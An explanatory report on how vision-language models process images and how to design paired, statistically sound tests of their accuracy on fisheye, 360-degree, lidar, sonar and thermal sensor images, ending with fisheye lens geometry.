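# Robustness of vision-language models to fisheye, 360-degree, lidar and sonar images

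## How vision-language models read an image, and what makes a sensor non-standard

A vision-language model is an AI system that takes images and text and answers in text. Examples include OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's Claude models and Alibaba's openly released Qwen3-VL family. These models can caption a picture, read a road sign or count the chairs around a table. They learn to do this from very large collections of pictures. Most of the photographs in these collections are perspective photographs, which are taken with an ordinary camera and show straight lines in the scene as straight.

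Vehicles, robots and survey instruments often carry other sensors. Gangopadhyay and Wong (2026), in *From Perspective to Fisheye Depth Estimation and Open-Vocabulary Segmentation*, describe platforms for autonomous driving and robotic manipulation that combine ordinary cameras with fisheye lenses, because the wide view covers more of the surroundings. Liang (2026), in *A Vision for Multisensory Intelligence*, writes that AI has advanced mainly in text, vision and audio, and lists lidar for transport and ocean sensing among the areas still open to it. Some engineers already use models built for photographs on such images. In *Vision-Language Models for Infrared Industrial Sensing in Additive Manufacturing Scene Description* (2025), the models are given thermal images of 3D printing without being retrained. Whether this works depends on how well a model performs under distribution shift, a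 difference between its training data and the data it is used on.

### From photograph to answer

Suppose someone uploads a 1,920 × 1,080 pixel frame from a dashboard camera and asks a Claude model whether the pedestrian is to the left or right of the parked van.

According to Anthropic's developer guide *Coordinates and bounding boxes*, the service shrinks an image before the model analyzes it, keeping its proportions, until it meets limits on both the longer side and the number of patches. Claude 4.7 and later models take this frame at full size. For earlier models, the service shrinks it to 1,456 by 819 pixels, which removes about 42% of its pixels.

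The service then adds blank pixels at the right and bottom and cuts the result into square patches. According to Anthropic's companion guide, *Vision*, each patch measures 28 by 28 pixels, so the full-size frame becomes 69 columns and 39 rows, or 2,691 patches. *Fisheye3R* (Duan, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives the general formula as N = HW/P², where H and W are the height and width of the image and P is the side of a patch. OpenAI uses 32-pixel patches for GPT-6 Astra, so the same frame becomes 60 columns and 34 rows, or 2,040 patches.

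These rules matter more for unusual images than for photographs. At its default setting, GPT-6 Astra accepts a 360-degree image of 7,680 by 3,840 pixels at full resolution, as 28,800 patches, each about 1.5 degrees of the surroundings wide. A current Claude model receives the same image reduced to 2,576 by 1,288 pixels, so each patch is almost 4 degrees wide. A tester who sends both models the same file is therefore comparing them on different amounts of detail.

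An image encoder turns each patch of an image into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through many layers, in which each vector takes in information from the others. The resulting vectors are called visual tokens. Many designs merge neighboring vectors to save computation. Gemma 3, a Google model from 2025, resizes every image to 896 by 896 pixels, cuts it into 4,096 patches, and averages their vectors down to 256 visual tokens, each covering 56 by 56 pixels (*Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models*, 2026). In *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), a token covers 28 by 28 pixels, so an 896-by-896 image would yield 1,024 tokens. A traffic cone 20 pixels wide fills about a third of a token's width in Gemma 3 and most of it in Muse Glimmer 30B. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), a primer on the field, describes the choice of patch size as a trade-off, since smaller patches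 keep finer detail but produce a longer sequence that takes more computation to process.

Position encoding records where each patch came from, so the model keeps the image's layout after cutting it up. According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), Qwen3-VL's encoder combines two methods. One adds a learned vector for each place in the grid and resizes the set of vectors to fit the image. The other, rotary encoding, rotates parts of each token's vector by angles that depend on the token's row and column, so that comparing two tokens reflects the offset between them. The *Kwai Keye-VL-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes the same pairing and notes that forcing every image to one fixed size, instead of keeping its original proportions, distorts layout, object shapes and small text.

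Both methods encode where a patch is in the flat image, but not the direction from which its light came. This hardly matters for a photograph, where further right in the image means further right in the scene. In a flattened 360-degree view, however, patches at the left and right edges show the same part of the room but are at opposite ends of the grid.

The last step connects the visual tokens to language. A small network projects each token to the width of the vectors that the language model uses for words. In Qwen3-VL, this network also merges each two-by-two block of neighboring tokens into one. The language model then processes the visual tokens and the words of the question as a single sequence and predicts its answer one piece at a time. The Qwen team first trained the connecting network alone, on about 67 billion tokens of captioned images, visual knowledge and text recognition, and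 then trained all the parts together on about a trillion more. No one programs in what a van looks like, so the model learns the link between a thing's appearance and its name from these examples.

Some recent models drop the separate encoder. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki et al., 2026) replaces each block of 16 by 16 pixels with one of 131,072 codes, which the language model handles like words. Unfamiliar sensors are still difficult for this model because it, too, has to learn from examples what the codes mean.

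OpenAI and Anthropic both state that their models do not receive file metadata. If a file records the lens type, temperature scale or scan range, the user has to include that information in the prompt. Sensor context is prompt text that supplies this kind of information.

### What a photograph takes for granted

An ordinary camera comes close to a simple geometric ideal, the pinhole model. Light from each point of the scene travels in a straight line through a tiny hole and lands on a flat surface behind it. If the incoming ray makes an angle θ with the camera's line of sight, the point appears at a distance r from the image center, where

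r = f tan(θ)

and f is the focal length, the distance from the hole to the surface. The rays from a straight edge all lie in one plane, and a plane meets a flat surface in a straight line, so straight edges stay straight.

The tangent in the pinhole formula also limits how wide a view the image can cover. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a point 30 degrees off the line of sight lands 577 pixels from the center. At 60 degrees it lands at 1,732 pixels, and at 80 degrees at 5,671. At 90 degrees the formula has no finite value, so a flat pinhole image cannot cover half of the surroundings, and very wide lenses follow other formulas for this reason.

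A normal photograph samples its narrow view fairly evenly. Measured outward from the center, one degree of the scene covers about a third more pixels at 30 degrees off center than it does in the middle, and four times as many at 60 degrees. Normal photographs have other regularities too. People hold cameras level, so trees and pedestrians appear upright. Sunlight and lamps produce the shading, so brightness carries information about shape, material and shadow.

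Training adjusts a model to use whatever helps it predict the text that goes with an image. Since these regularities hold in almost every photograph, training neither penalizes the model for relying on them nor indicates that they come from the camera rather than the world. Gangopadhyay and Wong write that the biases of the camera's geometry are "baked into" models in this way.

Their evidence and that of Duan and colleagues comes from related systems that estimate depth, label regions or reconstruct scenes in 3D, not from models that answer in text, but it still helps explain the cause. Duan and colleagues kept a reconstruction model called VGGT frozen and trained only a few added vectors, using photographs artificially distorted to look like fisheye images. On one set of fisheye images, the relative depth error fell from 0.287 to 0.234. The frozen model had evidently already learned useful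 information about such scenes, but the distortion had kept it from using that information.

In the guide that covers GPT-6 Astra, which answers in text, OpenAI warns that the model "struggles with panoramic and fisheye images" and may misinterpret rotated ones. Anthropic also warns of mistakes on rotated images. Neither company quantifies the problem in its warning, so measuring it requires experiments.

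### Geometric shift and measurement shift

A sensor's images can differ from ordinary photographs in where things appear or in what the pixel values mean. The first kind of difference is a geometric shift. Fisheye lenses cause one by fitting a very wide view into the frame, which bends straight lines, most strongly near the edge. A 360-degree camera captures every direction, and software has to flatten that sphere into a rectangle, which heavily stretches the areas near the top and bottom. Both still record visible light, so colors appear as they would in an ordinary photograph.

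A measurement shift is a change in what a pixel value stands for. A thermal camera records infrared radiation, which depends largely on temperature, and a depth image stores the distance to each point. Both kinds of image usually keep the outlines of a perspective photograph. A person in a thermal image has the same shape and position as in a photograph, but the bright areas are the warm ones.

Lidar and sonar images differ from ordinary photographs in both their geometry and what their pixel values represent. A lidar scanner times laser pulses to measure distances, and someone must choose a viewpoint and a color scale to turn the resulting points into a picture. An imaging sonar forms its picture from the direction, delay and strength of sound echoes, so one axis of the image may represent distance from the instrument instead of height.

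A measurement shift nearly always forces the user to choose how to turn sensor readings into colors, because models accept ordinary picture files with color channels. In the 3D-printing work, the researchers convert raw thermal images, which hold a single value per pixel, to three-channel pictures in three ways, using plain gray or one of two standard color maps, magma and viridis. The model receives quite different colors each time for the same heat in the scene.

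Yuan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Generalize LMMs to Versatile Visual Modalities via Fabricated Modality Synthesis*, argue that thermal, depth and X-ray images are different samplings of one physical world. On this view, a model can recognize a car in a thermal image by its outline and correctly report that the hood is orange without knowing that orange means hot. Recognizing the scene and understanding the measurement are separate abilities, and Yuan and colleagues supply sensor context for the second. The argument seems right for thermal and depth images, which preserve outlines, but it is weaker for sonar, where outlines can change.

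The distinction also affects what counts as a mistake. A fisheye image of a street contains much the same visual information as a photograph of it, rearranged, so a model can still be asked the color of a car, which an infrared image does not show. *MonoIR-RS* (2026), a project on infrared views from the air and from space, notes that phrases like "green field" or "blue roof" do not fit an infrared scene, so captions copied from color images make bad training text. Test questions copied from color images have the same problem. Recoloring a photograph cannot produce a faithful thermal image either, because the photograph never recorded temperature. *T-CLIP* (2026) reports that an image generator prompted for an infrared road scene often produced something like a recolored photograph, without the heat patterns of a real infrared image.

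### How much of this is in the training data

For most leading models, nobody outside the company knows how many training images came from non-standard sensors. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), an annual assessment of how much developers disclose, found that companies disclose least about their training data, their computing power and what happens to their models after release. Even detailed technical reports can omit these image counts. The Qwen team lists 30 million in-house samples for text recognition, 3 million web PDFs and 6 million captioned diagrams, but gives no count for fisheye, panoramic, lidar, sonar or thermal images.

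Apertus 1.5, a model from Swiss public institutions, is an exception because Xu and colleagues list every dataset. The smaller version drew on pools of 821.6 million image samples. The team sorted about 1% of six large sources by type and found that most sources were split roughly evenly between photographs and graphics such as logos, book covers and scientific plots. It is therefore a simplification to say that the model was trained on photographs. Such a model may process a false-color lidar scan more like a chart than like a picture of a street.

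The Apertus lists include medical and satellite images, some in the millions, though satellite and map material remains a small share. No dataset name indicates a dedicated collection of fisheye, 360-degree, lidar, sonar or thermal images, but the web collections surely contain some unlabeled ones. In the main stage of captioned training, the four dedicated sets for ultrasound, a medical relative of sonar, hold about 32,000 samples, while the largest web set holds 153.3 million. The lists for one open model don't show what GPT-6 Astra or Claude were trained on, since their makers may have bought or recorded their own sensor data.

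The public supply of images from non-standard sensors is limited in any case. *PanoWorld* (2026) gathered 570,321 full panoramas from existing datasets and the web, fewer than one for every 250 images in that single Apertus web set. For infrared, *MonoIR-RS* lists an earlier collection of 260,000 image-text pairs and provides 600,000 images of its own with 59,000 caption records. Comparable collections of color aerial and satellite images reach 5 million pairs.

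### Terms for reading a test result

A benchmark is a fixed set of images and questions with reference answers and a scoring rule. Accuracy is the share of questions that a model answers correctly. It means little without the chance level, which is the expected score from guessing. Chance is 25% for questions with four equally likely options and 50% for yes-or-no questions, so an accuracy of 55% is well above chance with four options but only slightly above it for yes-or-no questions. If "no" is the right answer to 70% of the questions, a model can score 70% by always answering "no", without using the images.

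This report gives differences between accuracies in percentage points, which are easy to confuse with relative changes. A fall from 80% on photographs to 60% on fisheye images is 20 percentage points, but a 25% relative reduction. On a four-option test, where guessing scores 25% on average, the same fall takes the model from 55 points above chance to 35, so it loses more than a third of its advantage over guessing.

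A zero-shot test evaluates a model on a sensor or task it was not trained on. Readers can check this for Apertus against the published lists of its training data, at least for dedicated datasets. For a closed model, "zero-shot" usually means only that the testers did no training themselves. Yuan and colleagues attribute any skill current models have with images from non-standard sensors mainly to the non-photographic data that developers happened to include in training. A good zero-shot score on thermal images may therefore reflect transfer from photographs, or it may reflect a few hundred thousand thermal images in an undisclosed training set.

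## Designing a test that isolates the effect of the sensor

OpenAI warns about panoramic and fisheye images but doesn't say how much they reduce accuracy. Comparing a model's accuracy on a set of fisheye images with a published score on photographs would not isolate the effect of the lens, because the two sets also differ in scenes, questions, image size and difficulty, any of which could explain the gap. A paired test rules out most of these explanations by asking the same question about the same scene in two kinds of image.

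The tester first states the claim, then pairs the scenes, fixes the question and prompt, chooses controls, scores the answers and reports the uncertainty. Settling the first four steps before seeing any scores keeps the tester from picking the version of the test that gives the hoped-for result.

### From a claim to matched pairs

To make a claim like "vision-language models fail on fisheye images" testable, specify the model and its settings, the sensor, the task and the smallest drop in performance that would matter. For a delivery robot, the claim might be that GPT-6 Astra, at its default image detail, correctly picks the nearer of two objects at least 5 percentage points less often in 180-degree fisheye images than in ordinary photographs of the same scenes.

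Good image pairs come from two sensors mounted side by side and triggered together, since a pedestrian can leave the view in the second between two shots. Rendering both images from one recorded scene avoids the timing problem. Duan and colleagues rendered a single indoor dataset under several fisheye formulas, so differences in results between lenses could not come from differences between datasets. Su, Tang and colleagues (2026) apply the same logic to sonar in *SonarLLM*, holding the scene and sonar image fixed and varying only how murky the water looks to the optical camera.

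Both images also need to contain similar amounts of evidence for the answer. *UrbanFeel* (2025), a benchmark of city scenes, compared single street views with panoramas and found an average advantage of 11.7% for the single views. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 69.4% on single views and 54.9% on panoramas. Panoramas are distorted but also show far more of the street, so this comparison cannot separate the effect of the distortion from that of the extra content. A panorama can also contain less than the images it is compared with. *More than the Sum* (2026) compares six separate camera images with one stitched panorama, which has fewer pixels because stitching crops the top and bottom. A tester can reduce both problems by asking only about objects that appear in both images and by matching the objects' size in pixels after the service has resized the files.

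The reference answer must still be correct after the image changes. *VISTA* (2026), a robotics project, used an image generator to turn photographs into fisheye-style pictures, then discarded every question whose answer was a pixel coordinate, because the warp had moved the pixels. Counting questions also need checking, because a fisheye image of a whole room may show chairs that an ordinary photograph leaves out.

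Both images in a pair get the same prompt. Adding "this is a fisheye image" to only one prompt would change the instructions as well as the image. To learn whether sensor context helps, the tester runs both images with and without it, which gives four scores.

### The ladder of controls

A gap in a model's accuracy between photographs and real fisheye images still has several possible causes. Testing the model on two intermediate kinds of image and subtracting the scores helps to separate them. Software makes the first kind by warping the photographs into a fisheye shape, and the second by converting the real fisheye images back to a perspective view. Suppose, for illustration, that the model scores 80% on photographs, 70% on warped photographs, 62% on real fisheye images and 74% on fisheye images converted back.

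| Comparison | What the gap measures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph minus warped photograph | The bent geometry | 80 − 70 = 10 |
| Warped photograph minus real fisheye image | Everything else the real lens changes, such as blur, exposure and uneven sharpness | 70 − 62 = 8 |
| Converted image minus real fisheye image | What undoing the geometry wins back | 74 − 62 = 12 |
| Photograph minus converted image | What conversion cannot restore | 80 − 74 = 6 |

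The first two gaps add up to the full loss of 18 points, and so do the last two. In this example, converting the images before showing them to the model recovers two-thirds of the loss, and the rest needs another remedy.

Warping an image also blurs fine detail slightly, because software computes the new pixel values by blending old ones. This blur alone makes some models perform worse. An easy extra control is to warp a photograph and then warp it straight back. Any drop in performance on that image comes from the blending, since the geometry is normal again.

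Warping a typical photograph also does not reproduce the outer part of a 180-degree fisheye image, where the bending is strongest, because the photograph covers much less of the scene. A 360-degree image or a 3D scan solves this problem, since software can render both a photograph and a full fisheye view from either one.

Converting an image back to a perspective view also has limits. A perspective view stretches the scene toward its edges, so a single very wide view is an unusual picture. Several narrower views look more like normal photographs, but the model must combine them, which is a different task.

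For 360-degree images, a test can also compare two ways of flattening the same sphere. The survey *Panoramic Scene Understanding* (2026) notes that no standard panoramic benchmark requires testing on a different flattening from the one used in training. A good score may therefore reflect familiarity with one layout.

For a measurement shift, part of the ladder is missing because software cannot compute a true thermal image from a photograph. The tester can still add partial steps between the photograph and the thermal image. Testing on a grayscale photograph measures the effect of losing color, and testing on a photograph in the thermal image's false colors measures the effect of strange coloring. The remaining difference in performance on the real thermal image reflects the heat pattern and any difference in sharpness between the two cameras.

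### Can computed distortions replace a real sensor?

Recording real pairs is expensive, while software can distort a thousand photographs in minutes. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader et al., 2025) tested whether models' scores on computed distortions predict their scores on real images of fog, night, rain and snow. The models label every pixel of a street scene. Averaged over 15 distortions, the correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.759, where 1 would mean a perfect straight-line relationship.

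Individual distortions varied widely in how well they tracked real conditions. Computed snow tracked real snow well (0.867), but computed fog tracked real fog poorly (0.349), and brightness changes tracked real night scenes poorly (0.270). Computed frost tracked real fog better (0.680) than computed fog did, so the fact that a distortion looks realistic to a person is weak evidence that it is a good substitute for the real condition.

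Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that computed distortions are a reliable proxy overall. Their study covers no lenses, lidar, sonar or thermal cameras, so that conclusion doesn't extend to sensors. Its models also don't answer in text. In addition, a correlation describes how models rank, not how much accuracy they lose. If every model lost twice as much accuracy in real fog as in computed fog, the correlation could still be perfect, but a tester who relied on computed fog would underestimate the loss by half.

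*VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) is the widest test of computed distortions on vision-language models. It used 49 distortions, 42 at three strengths and seven that were either on or off, for 133 settings in all. The 11 models came from four openly released families: Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5, Molmo2 and Gemma 3. Each model answered 869 questions from MMBench, which tests general perception and reasoning, and 532 from MMMU-Pro, which has harder questions from academic and professional subjects.

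How bad an image looked to a person poorly predicted how much accuracy fell. On MMBench, a strong change in brightness lowered accuracy by 1.6 percentage points on average, while a mild "glass blur" lowered it by 8.1. The largest drops, up to 34 points, came from resampling (recomputing the image's pixels at a different resolution) and elastic distortion (warping the image unevenly). Turning the image upside down lowered accuracy by 10.3 points and inverting its colors by 10.1, but removing color lowered it by only 3.2.

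These results give a reason to expect models to make more errors with sensors that move things around in the image, which is why the warp-and-return control above is worth running. They don't measure that effect, because none of the 49 distortions is a fisheye lens or a flattened 360-degree view, and the benchmark has no lidar, sonar or thermal images. Elastic distortion is irregular, unlike a lens, which bends a scene smoothly and in the same way every time. The flip results have a further weakness. Saxena and colleagues keep the original reference answers, so a model that correctly reports an object's new position after a left-right flip is marked wrong.

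The version of *VLM-RobustBench* published at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026 extends the test to 15 models in five families, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, and reports the same main findings.

*On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (Koddenbrock, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025) presents DeepBench, in which a tester describes the setting in words and GPT-4o picks suitable distortions from a fixed list. The team ran this ten times for each of six settings and kept the majority choice. GPT-4o chose brightness, contrast and rotation for almost every setting, and it also chose artificial clouds for satellite images.

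DeepBench can also work without reference answers. Its label flip probability is the share of distorted copies on which the model's answer differs from its answer on the original. A tester with 500 unlabeled pairs of photographs and fisheye images could similarly find the pairs on which the model's answers differ and check those by hand.

A low flip rate doesn't prove that a model is good, though, because a model that calls every object a car never flips. *Unveiling the Lack of LVLM Robustness to Fundamental Visual Variations* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested 21 models on objects that were moved, resized and rotated, and gave each model an accuracy score and a robustness score that rewards stable answers. One version of LLaVA 1.6, an open model, named rotated objects correctly only 1.9% of the time, barely above the 1.1% expected from guessing among 90 classes, but received a robustness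 score of 100.

DeepBench, by Koddenbrock and colleagues, lacks most of what a sensor test needs. It tests CLIP, SigLIP and ALIGN, which match images to a list of labels but do not write answers. The images are small, at 224 by 224 pixels. The driving data come from KITTI, a collection of street recordings from several sensors, but DeepBench uses only crops of the color photographs.

Computed distortions are therefore good for screening models and for isolating geometry. The ladder uses them to isolate geometry, but the test must still include the real sensor image.

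### Baselines for text, chance and people

Some questions can be answered without the image. On MMMU-Pro, Qwen3-VL-4B got 31.5% right with the images and about 24% without them, while guessing among ten options would give 10%. The images added only about 7 points, so distorting them could do little to lower the score. On average, the distortions raised this model's score by about half a point, which is small enough to be noise.

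A text-only run, with the same questions and no image, exposes the problem. Saxena and colleagues call the difference between the two scores the visual gain and divide each loss by it:

relative loss = (score on normal images − score on distorted images) / (score on normal images − score without images)

If the model in the ladder example scored 40% without images, its fall from 80% to 62% would remove 18 of the 40 points that photographs contribute, or 45%. A loss of 100% would mean that the model did no better with the sensor image than with no image. The text-only run is especially important for thermal images. *ThermEval* (2026) reports that models asked for a temperature often gave a standard human body temperature instead of reading the picture.

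A human baseline separates two reasons for a loss. The sensor may have failed to record the answer, or the model may have failed to read it. Suppose people score 95% on photographs and 70% on sonar images of the same scenes, while a model falls from 90% to 40%. People lose 25 points and the model loses 50. At most 25 points of the model's loss can come from missing information, and the other 25 are the model's own failure on sonar:

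model's own failure on sonar = model's loss − people's loss

The "at most" is needed because people may also miss things that the image contains. If the volunteers have never seen a sonar image, part of the human loss comes from inexperience, and subtracting it understates the model's own share of the loss. Trained operators make a fairer baseline. They should see the same file as the model, at the same resolution, and have no zoom tool unless the model has one too.

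People also need to be tested on the photographs, because they make mistakes even on easy questions. In *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), four people answered each of 315 questions meant to be easy, and about 20% of the individual answers were wrong, nearly always because the person made a slip. *360° Image Perception with MLLMs* (Tran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports scores of 86.3% for people and 46.5% for the best model on 360-degree images. These scores show that people could find most of the answers, but without scores on photographs they don't show how much of the gap comes from the 360-degree format.

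### Scoring the answers

Multiple-choice scores can reflect a model's tendency to pick options in a particular position. To control for this, Tran and colleagues ask each question four times and rotate the options, so 1,532 questions become 6,128 trials. A model that always picks the first option then scores exactly 25%. A stricter rule counts a question as correct only if the model gets it right in all four orders, which lowers the chance of guessing correctly from 25% to 0.4%.

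Free-text answers usually need a judge model to compare them with a reference, and the judge can make mistakes. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Gemini 3.1 Pro graded the answers, and Claude Fable 5.2 later flagged 3% of those marked wrong as possibly correct. That check covered only answers marked wrong, so it doesn't measure how often the judge accepted a wrong one. For a sensor test, a person should review a sample of both accepted and rejected answers, drawn equally from photographs and sensor images, because a judge that is more lenient on one type of image can create a score gap even if the model does equally well on both.

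Two judges can also sort errors by cause. On that task, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon agreed in 84% of cases. Cohen's kappa corrects such a figure for luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kelly and colleagues report a kappa of 0.81, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 16% agreement. Judges that agree this often can still both be wrong, because two models can make the same mistakes, and shared mistakes are likely on sonar images.

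The test could give a model credit for declining to answer, because a robot that reports that an image is unreadable is safer than one that reports an obstacle that isn't there. Wang and Nalisnick (2026), in *Are Vision Language Models Robust to Classic Uncertainty Challenges?*, tested models from 2024 and early 2025 on noisy, ambiguous and irrelevant images. When the prompt allowed the answer "unknown", the models were much more accurate on the noisy photographs they still classified.

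The same instruction worked unevenly on specialist images. Wang and Nalisnick showed models 1,000 heart traces and 500 pictures of random lines, and asked them to classify the traces and reject the rest. GPT-4o-mini rejected all the random lines, but only 36% of its rejections were correct, so it must also have rejected about 890 of the real traces. On telescope images of galaxies, the models declined too rarely. Their accuracy fell as the galaxies became harder to classify, and the option to decline barely helped.

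Wang and Nalisnick also measured uncertainty without reference answers, by having the model caption each image 20 times and checking how much the captions differed. The captions varied more as photographs got noisier, but they varied equally for clear and ambiguous galaxies. Consistent captions for a lidar or sonar image are therefore weak evidence that the model has interpreted it correctly.

A fair report gives both the share of questions the model answered and its accuracy on those. If a single score is needed, deducting one-third of a point for each wrong answer gives blind guessing among four options an average score of zero. Out of 100 questions, a model that answers all of them and gets 50 right then scores 33.3 points, while one that answers 60 and gets 45 right scores 40. When the sensor doesn't capture the information needed to answer a question, such as the color of a car in an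 infrared image, declining is the correct answer and earns full credit.

### Asking more than once

Models often give different answers to the same question on different tries. Kelly and colleagues ran each of their 544 questions six times and grouped the questions into families of four close variants. For a question with c correct answers in n tries, their measure of consistency is the probability that k tries drawn at random are all correct:

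pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(c, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the c correct tries, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k of all n tries. With five correct answers in six tries, single-try accuracy is 83%, but the chance that four tries drawn from the six are all correct is 5/15, or 33%.

The strictest score requires four correct tries on each of the four variants. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 97.8% on single tries and 92.4% on this measure. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 91.2% and 63.0%, with refusals accounting for 4.4 points of the difference. Visual perception caused 73% of wrong answers across the 18 models, and more reasoning did little to reduce these errors. Switching Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high reasoning effort raised its strict score by 42.4 points on mathematical and rule-based questions, but by only 3.1 points on vision questions.

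Even the best current models do not always give the same answer when shown the same ordinary picture twice. A tester who runs each image once may mistake this variation for an effect of the sensor. Running both images in every pair more than once shows how much the answers vary when the image stays the same.

Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model in a trial panel had failed, and they say that the resulting set does not represent everyday use. Choosing questions this way would be a mistake in a sensor test. If a tester kept only the questions that a model had failed on fisheye images, the model would appear to have a fisheye problem even if it erred at random on both fisheye and ordinary images.

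Kelly and colleagues published 112 of the questions and kept 432 private to limit data leakage, in which test questions end up in training data. In a paired test, leakage can make the sensor's effect look larger than it is. If the photographs come from a well-known public dataset, a model may have trained on them with their captions but never on the matching lidar scans, and memorization then raises its score on the photographs only. Using new recordings and keeping both the photographs and the scans private avoids this.

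### How many pairs are enough

Suppose a model answers 150 four-option questions and gets 25% right. The standard error, which measures how far a score typically strays by chance, is

√(0.25 × 0.75 / 150) = 0.035

The 95% margin of error is 1.96 times the standard error, or about 7 percentage points either way. The model's true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 18% to 32%, so the test cannot distinguish weak ability from none.

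Suppose the model gets 53 of 150 questions right on photographs (35%) and 38 of 150 right on fisheye images (25%). If these were two unrelated sets of questions, the margin of error on the 10-point gap would be about 10.3 points. The interval would run from just below zero to about 20 points, so the gap would not be statistically significant at the 5% level.

With pairs, the tester can look at individual questions:

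| | Fisheye right | Fisheye wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Photograph right** | 28 | 25 |
| **Photograph wrong** | 10 | 87 |

McNemar's test ignores the 115 questions on which both images led to the same result, since they carry no information about which image is harder. That leaves 35 disagreements. If the lens made no difference, each would be as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. A split at least as uneven as 25 to 10 happens in about 1.7% of such sets of tosses, so the gap is significant. A quick approximation divides the squared difference by the sum:

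(25 − 10)² / (25 + 10) = 6.4

A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. Significance depends on the number of disagreements as well as the gap. A split of 45 to 30 is also a 10-point gap, but it gives 3.0, which is not significant.

The test gives only a yes or no, and a reader also needs the size of the effect. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) gives a formula for comparing two models on shared questions, which applies equally well to one model on two kinds of image. The tester subtracts the two scores for each question, divides the variance of the differences by the number of questions, and takes the square root to get the standard error. The 95% margin is about twice the standard error. Here it is 7.6 points, so the loss is probably between 2 and 18 points. The formula also works for scores averaged over repeated tries,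 unlike the simple form of McNemar's test.

Several questions about one image are not independent evidence, and neither are several tries at one question. Tran and colleagues' 6,128 trials used 1,532 questions about 643 images. The software library *evalci* (2026), which compares model scores, accounts for this by drawing whole groups at random thousands of times and measuring how much the result varies. For a sensor test, the natural group is a scene and everything asked about it. Researchers often neglect such details, and *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research that found standard errors in typical evaluations to be 40 to 60% too small. At that rate, a published margin of error of 7 points should have been 12 or more.

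Testing many sensors or settings produces false alarms. At the 5% level, 133 settings with no real effect would yield about seven "significant" results. Holm's correction, which *evalci* includes, compares the smallest p-value (the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there is no effect) with 5% divided by the number of comparisons. If the fisheye result above were the strongest of five comparisons, its p-value of 1.7% would miss the 1% threshold.

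A non-significant result does not show that a sensor is harmless. To support that claim, the tester chooses a tolerable loss in advance, say 5 points, and checks that the loss stays below it across the whole margin of error. With 150 pairs like these, the margin is too wide for that, whatever the scores. If disagreements remain as common as in the example, a test needs about 180 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting a true 10-point loss, and about 730 for a 5-point loss. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends averaging several answers per question to reduce noise, which helps when extra scenes are hard to record.

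### Scores from older models

Most published sensor tests cover models that their makers have since replaced, and a single update can change a result substantially. On the vision questions in *Humanity's First Exam*, the strict score rose from 30.5% for Claude Fable 5.1 to 62.4% for Claude Fable 5.2, and from 73.9% for GPT-6 Astra to 90.2% for GPT-6.2 Astra. The strongest model Fan and colleagues tested was GPT-4o, so the low accuracies they reported on moved and rotated objects describe an earlier generation of models.

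The gap between a model's scores on two kinds of input can go out of date as quickly as the scores themselves. Claude Fable 5.1's strict score was 46.4 points lower on questions with images than on text alone, while GPT-6.2 Astra's was 8.0 points lower. A fisheye gap published in 2025 is therefore a good reason to test a current model for the same weakness, but it doesn't reliably indicate how large that weakness will be.

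An old study's human baseline stays valid as long as its images and questions do, and so does a finding that a sensor never recorded some piece of information. The no-image score needs to be rerun, since newer models may guess better from the text. If the old images are available, rerunning a few hundred pairs on the current model usually takes less work than deciding what the old score implies. The new report should record the model version, reasoning effort, image size and date beside every score, so that the next tester can tell what has changed.

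## Testing on fisheye images

The geometric shift in a fisheye image comes from the formula that the lens follows in place of the pinhole one. The simplest is the equidistant formula,

r = f θ

with the same symbols as the pinhole formula, r = f tan(θ), but with the angle θ in radians (one radian is about 57 degrees). With a focal length of 300 pixels, a point lands at these distances from the center:

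| Angle from the line of sight | Pinhole camera | Equidistant fisheye |
|---|---|---|
| 30° | 173 pixels | 157 pixels |
| 60° | 520 pixels | 314 pixels |
| 80° | 1,701 pixels | 419 pixels |
| 90° | no finite position | 471 pixels |

Everything in front of the fisheye camera fits into a circle 942 pixels across, and many lenses see past 90 degrees.

Real lenses only approximate this formula. Engineers calibrate a lens by photographing a known pattern, such as a checkerboard, and fitting a more flexible formula to the places where its corners land. A common choice is the Kannala-Brandt model,

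r = k₀θ + k₁θ³ + k₂θ⁵ + k₃θ⁷ + k₄θ⁹

in which the k values are the fitted numbers. The equidistant lens is the case where k₀ equals f and the rest are zero.

A test report that says only "fisheye" is too vague, because the lens formula affects the result. Duan and colleagues rendered rooms under different lens formulas. On these images, the unadapted 3D reconstruction model π³ had an error of 0.219 with the equidistant formula and 0.375 with the orthographic one, r = f sin(θ), which compresses the rim of the image much more.

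### What happens to objects near the rim

An equidistant fisheye lens gives every degree outward from the center the same 5.2 pixels, so the rim is compressed, as papers often describe it, only in comparison with a pinhole image. The larger loss of resolution affects the whole image, because fitting the view onto the sensor requires a short focal length. A photograph with a focal length of 1,000 pixels has 17.5 pixels per degree at its center, so a face 4 degrees wide spans 70 pixels there, or two and a half of Claude's 28-pixel patches. In the fisheye image, the same face spans 21 pixels, less than one patch.

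The lens also distorts shapes, stretching them around the circle by a factor of θ/sin(θ), which is 1.21 at 60 degrees and 1.42 at 80. A ball near the rim therefore becomes an oval, longer along the rim than toward it. A pinhole image instead stretches a ball outward from the center.

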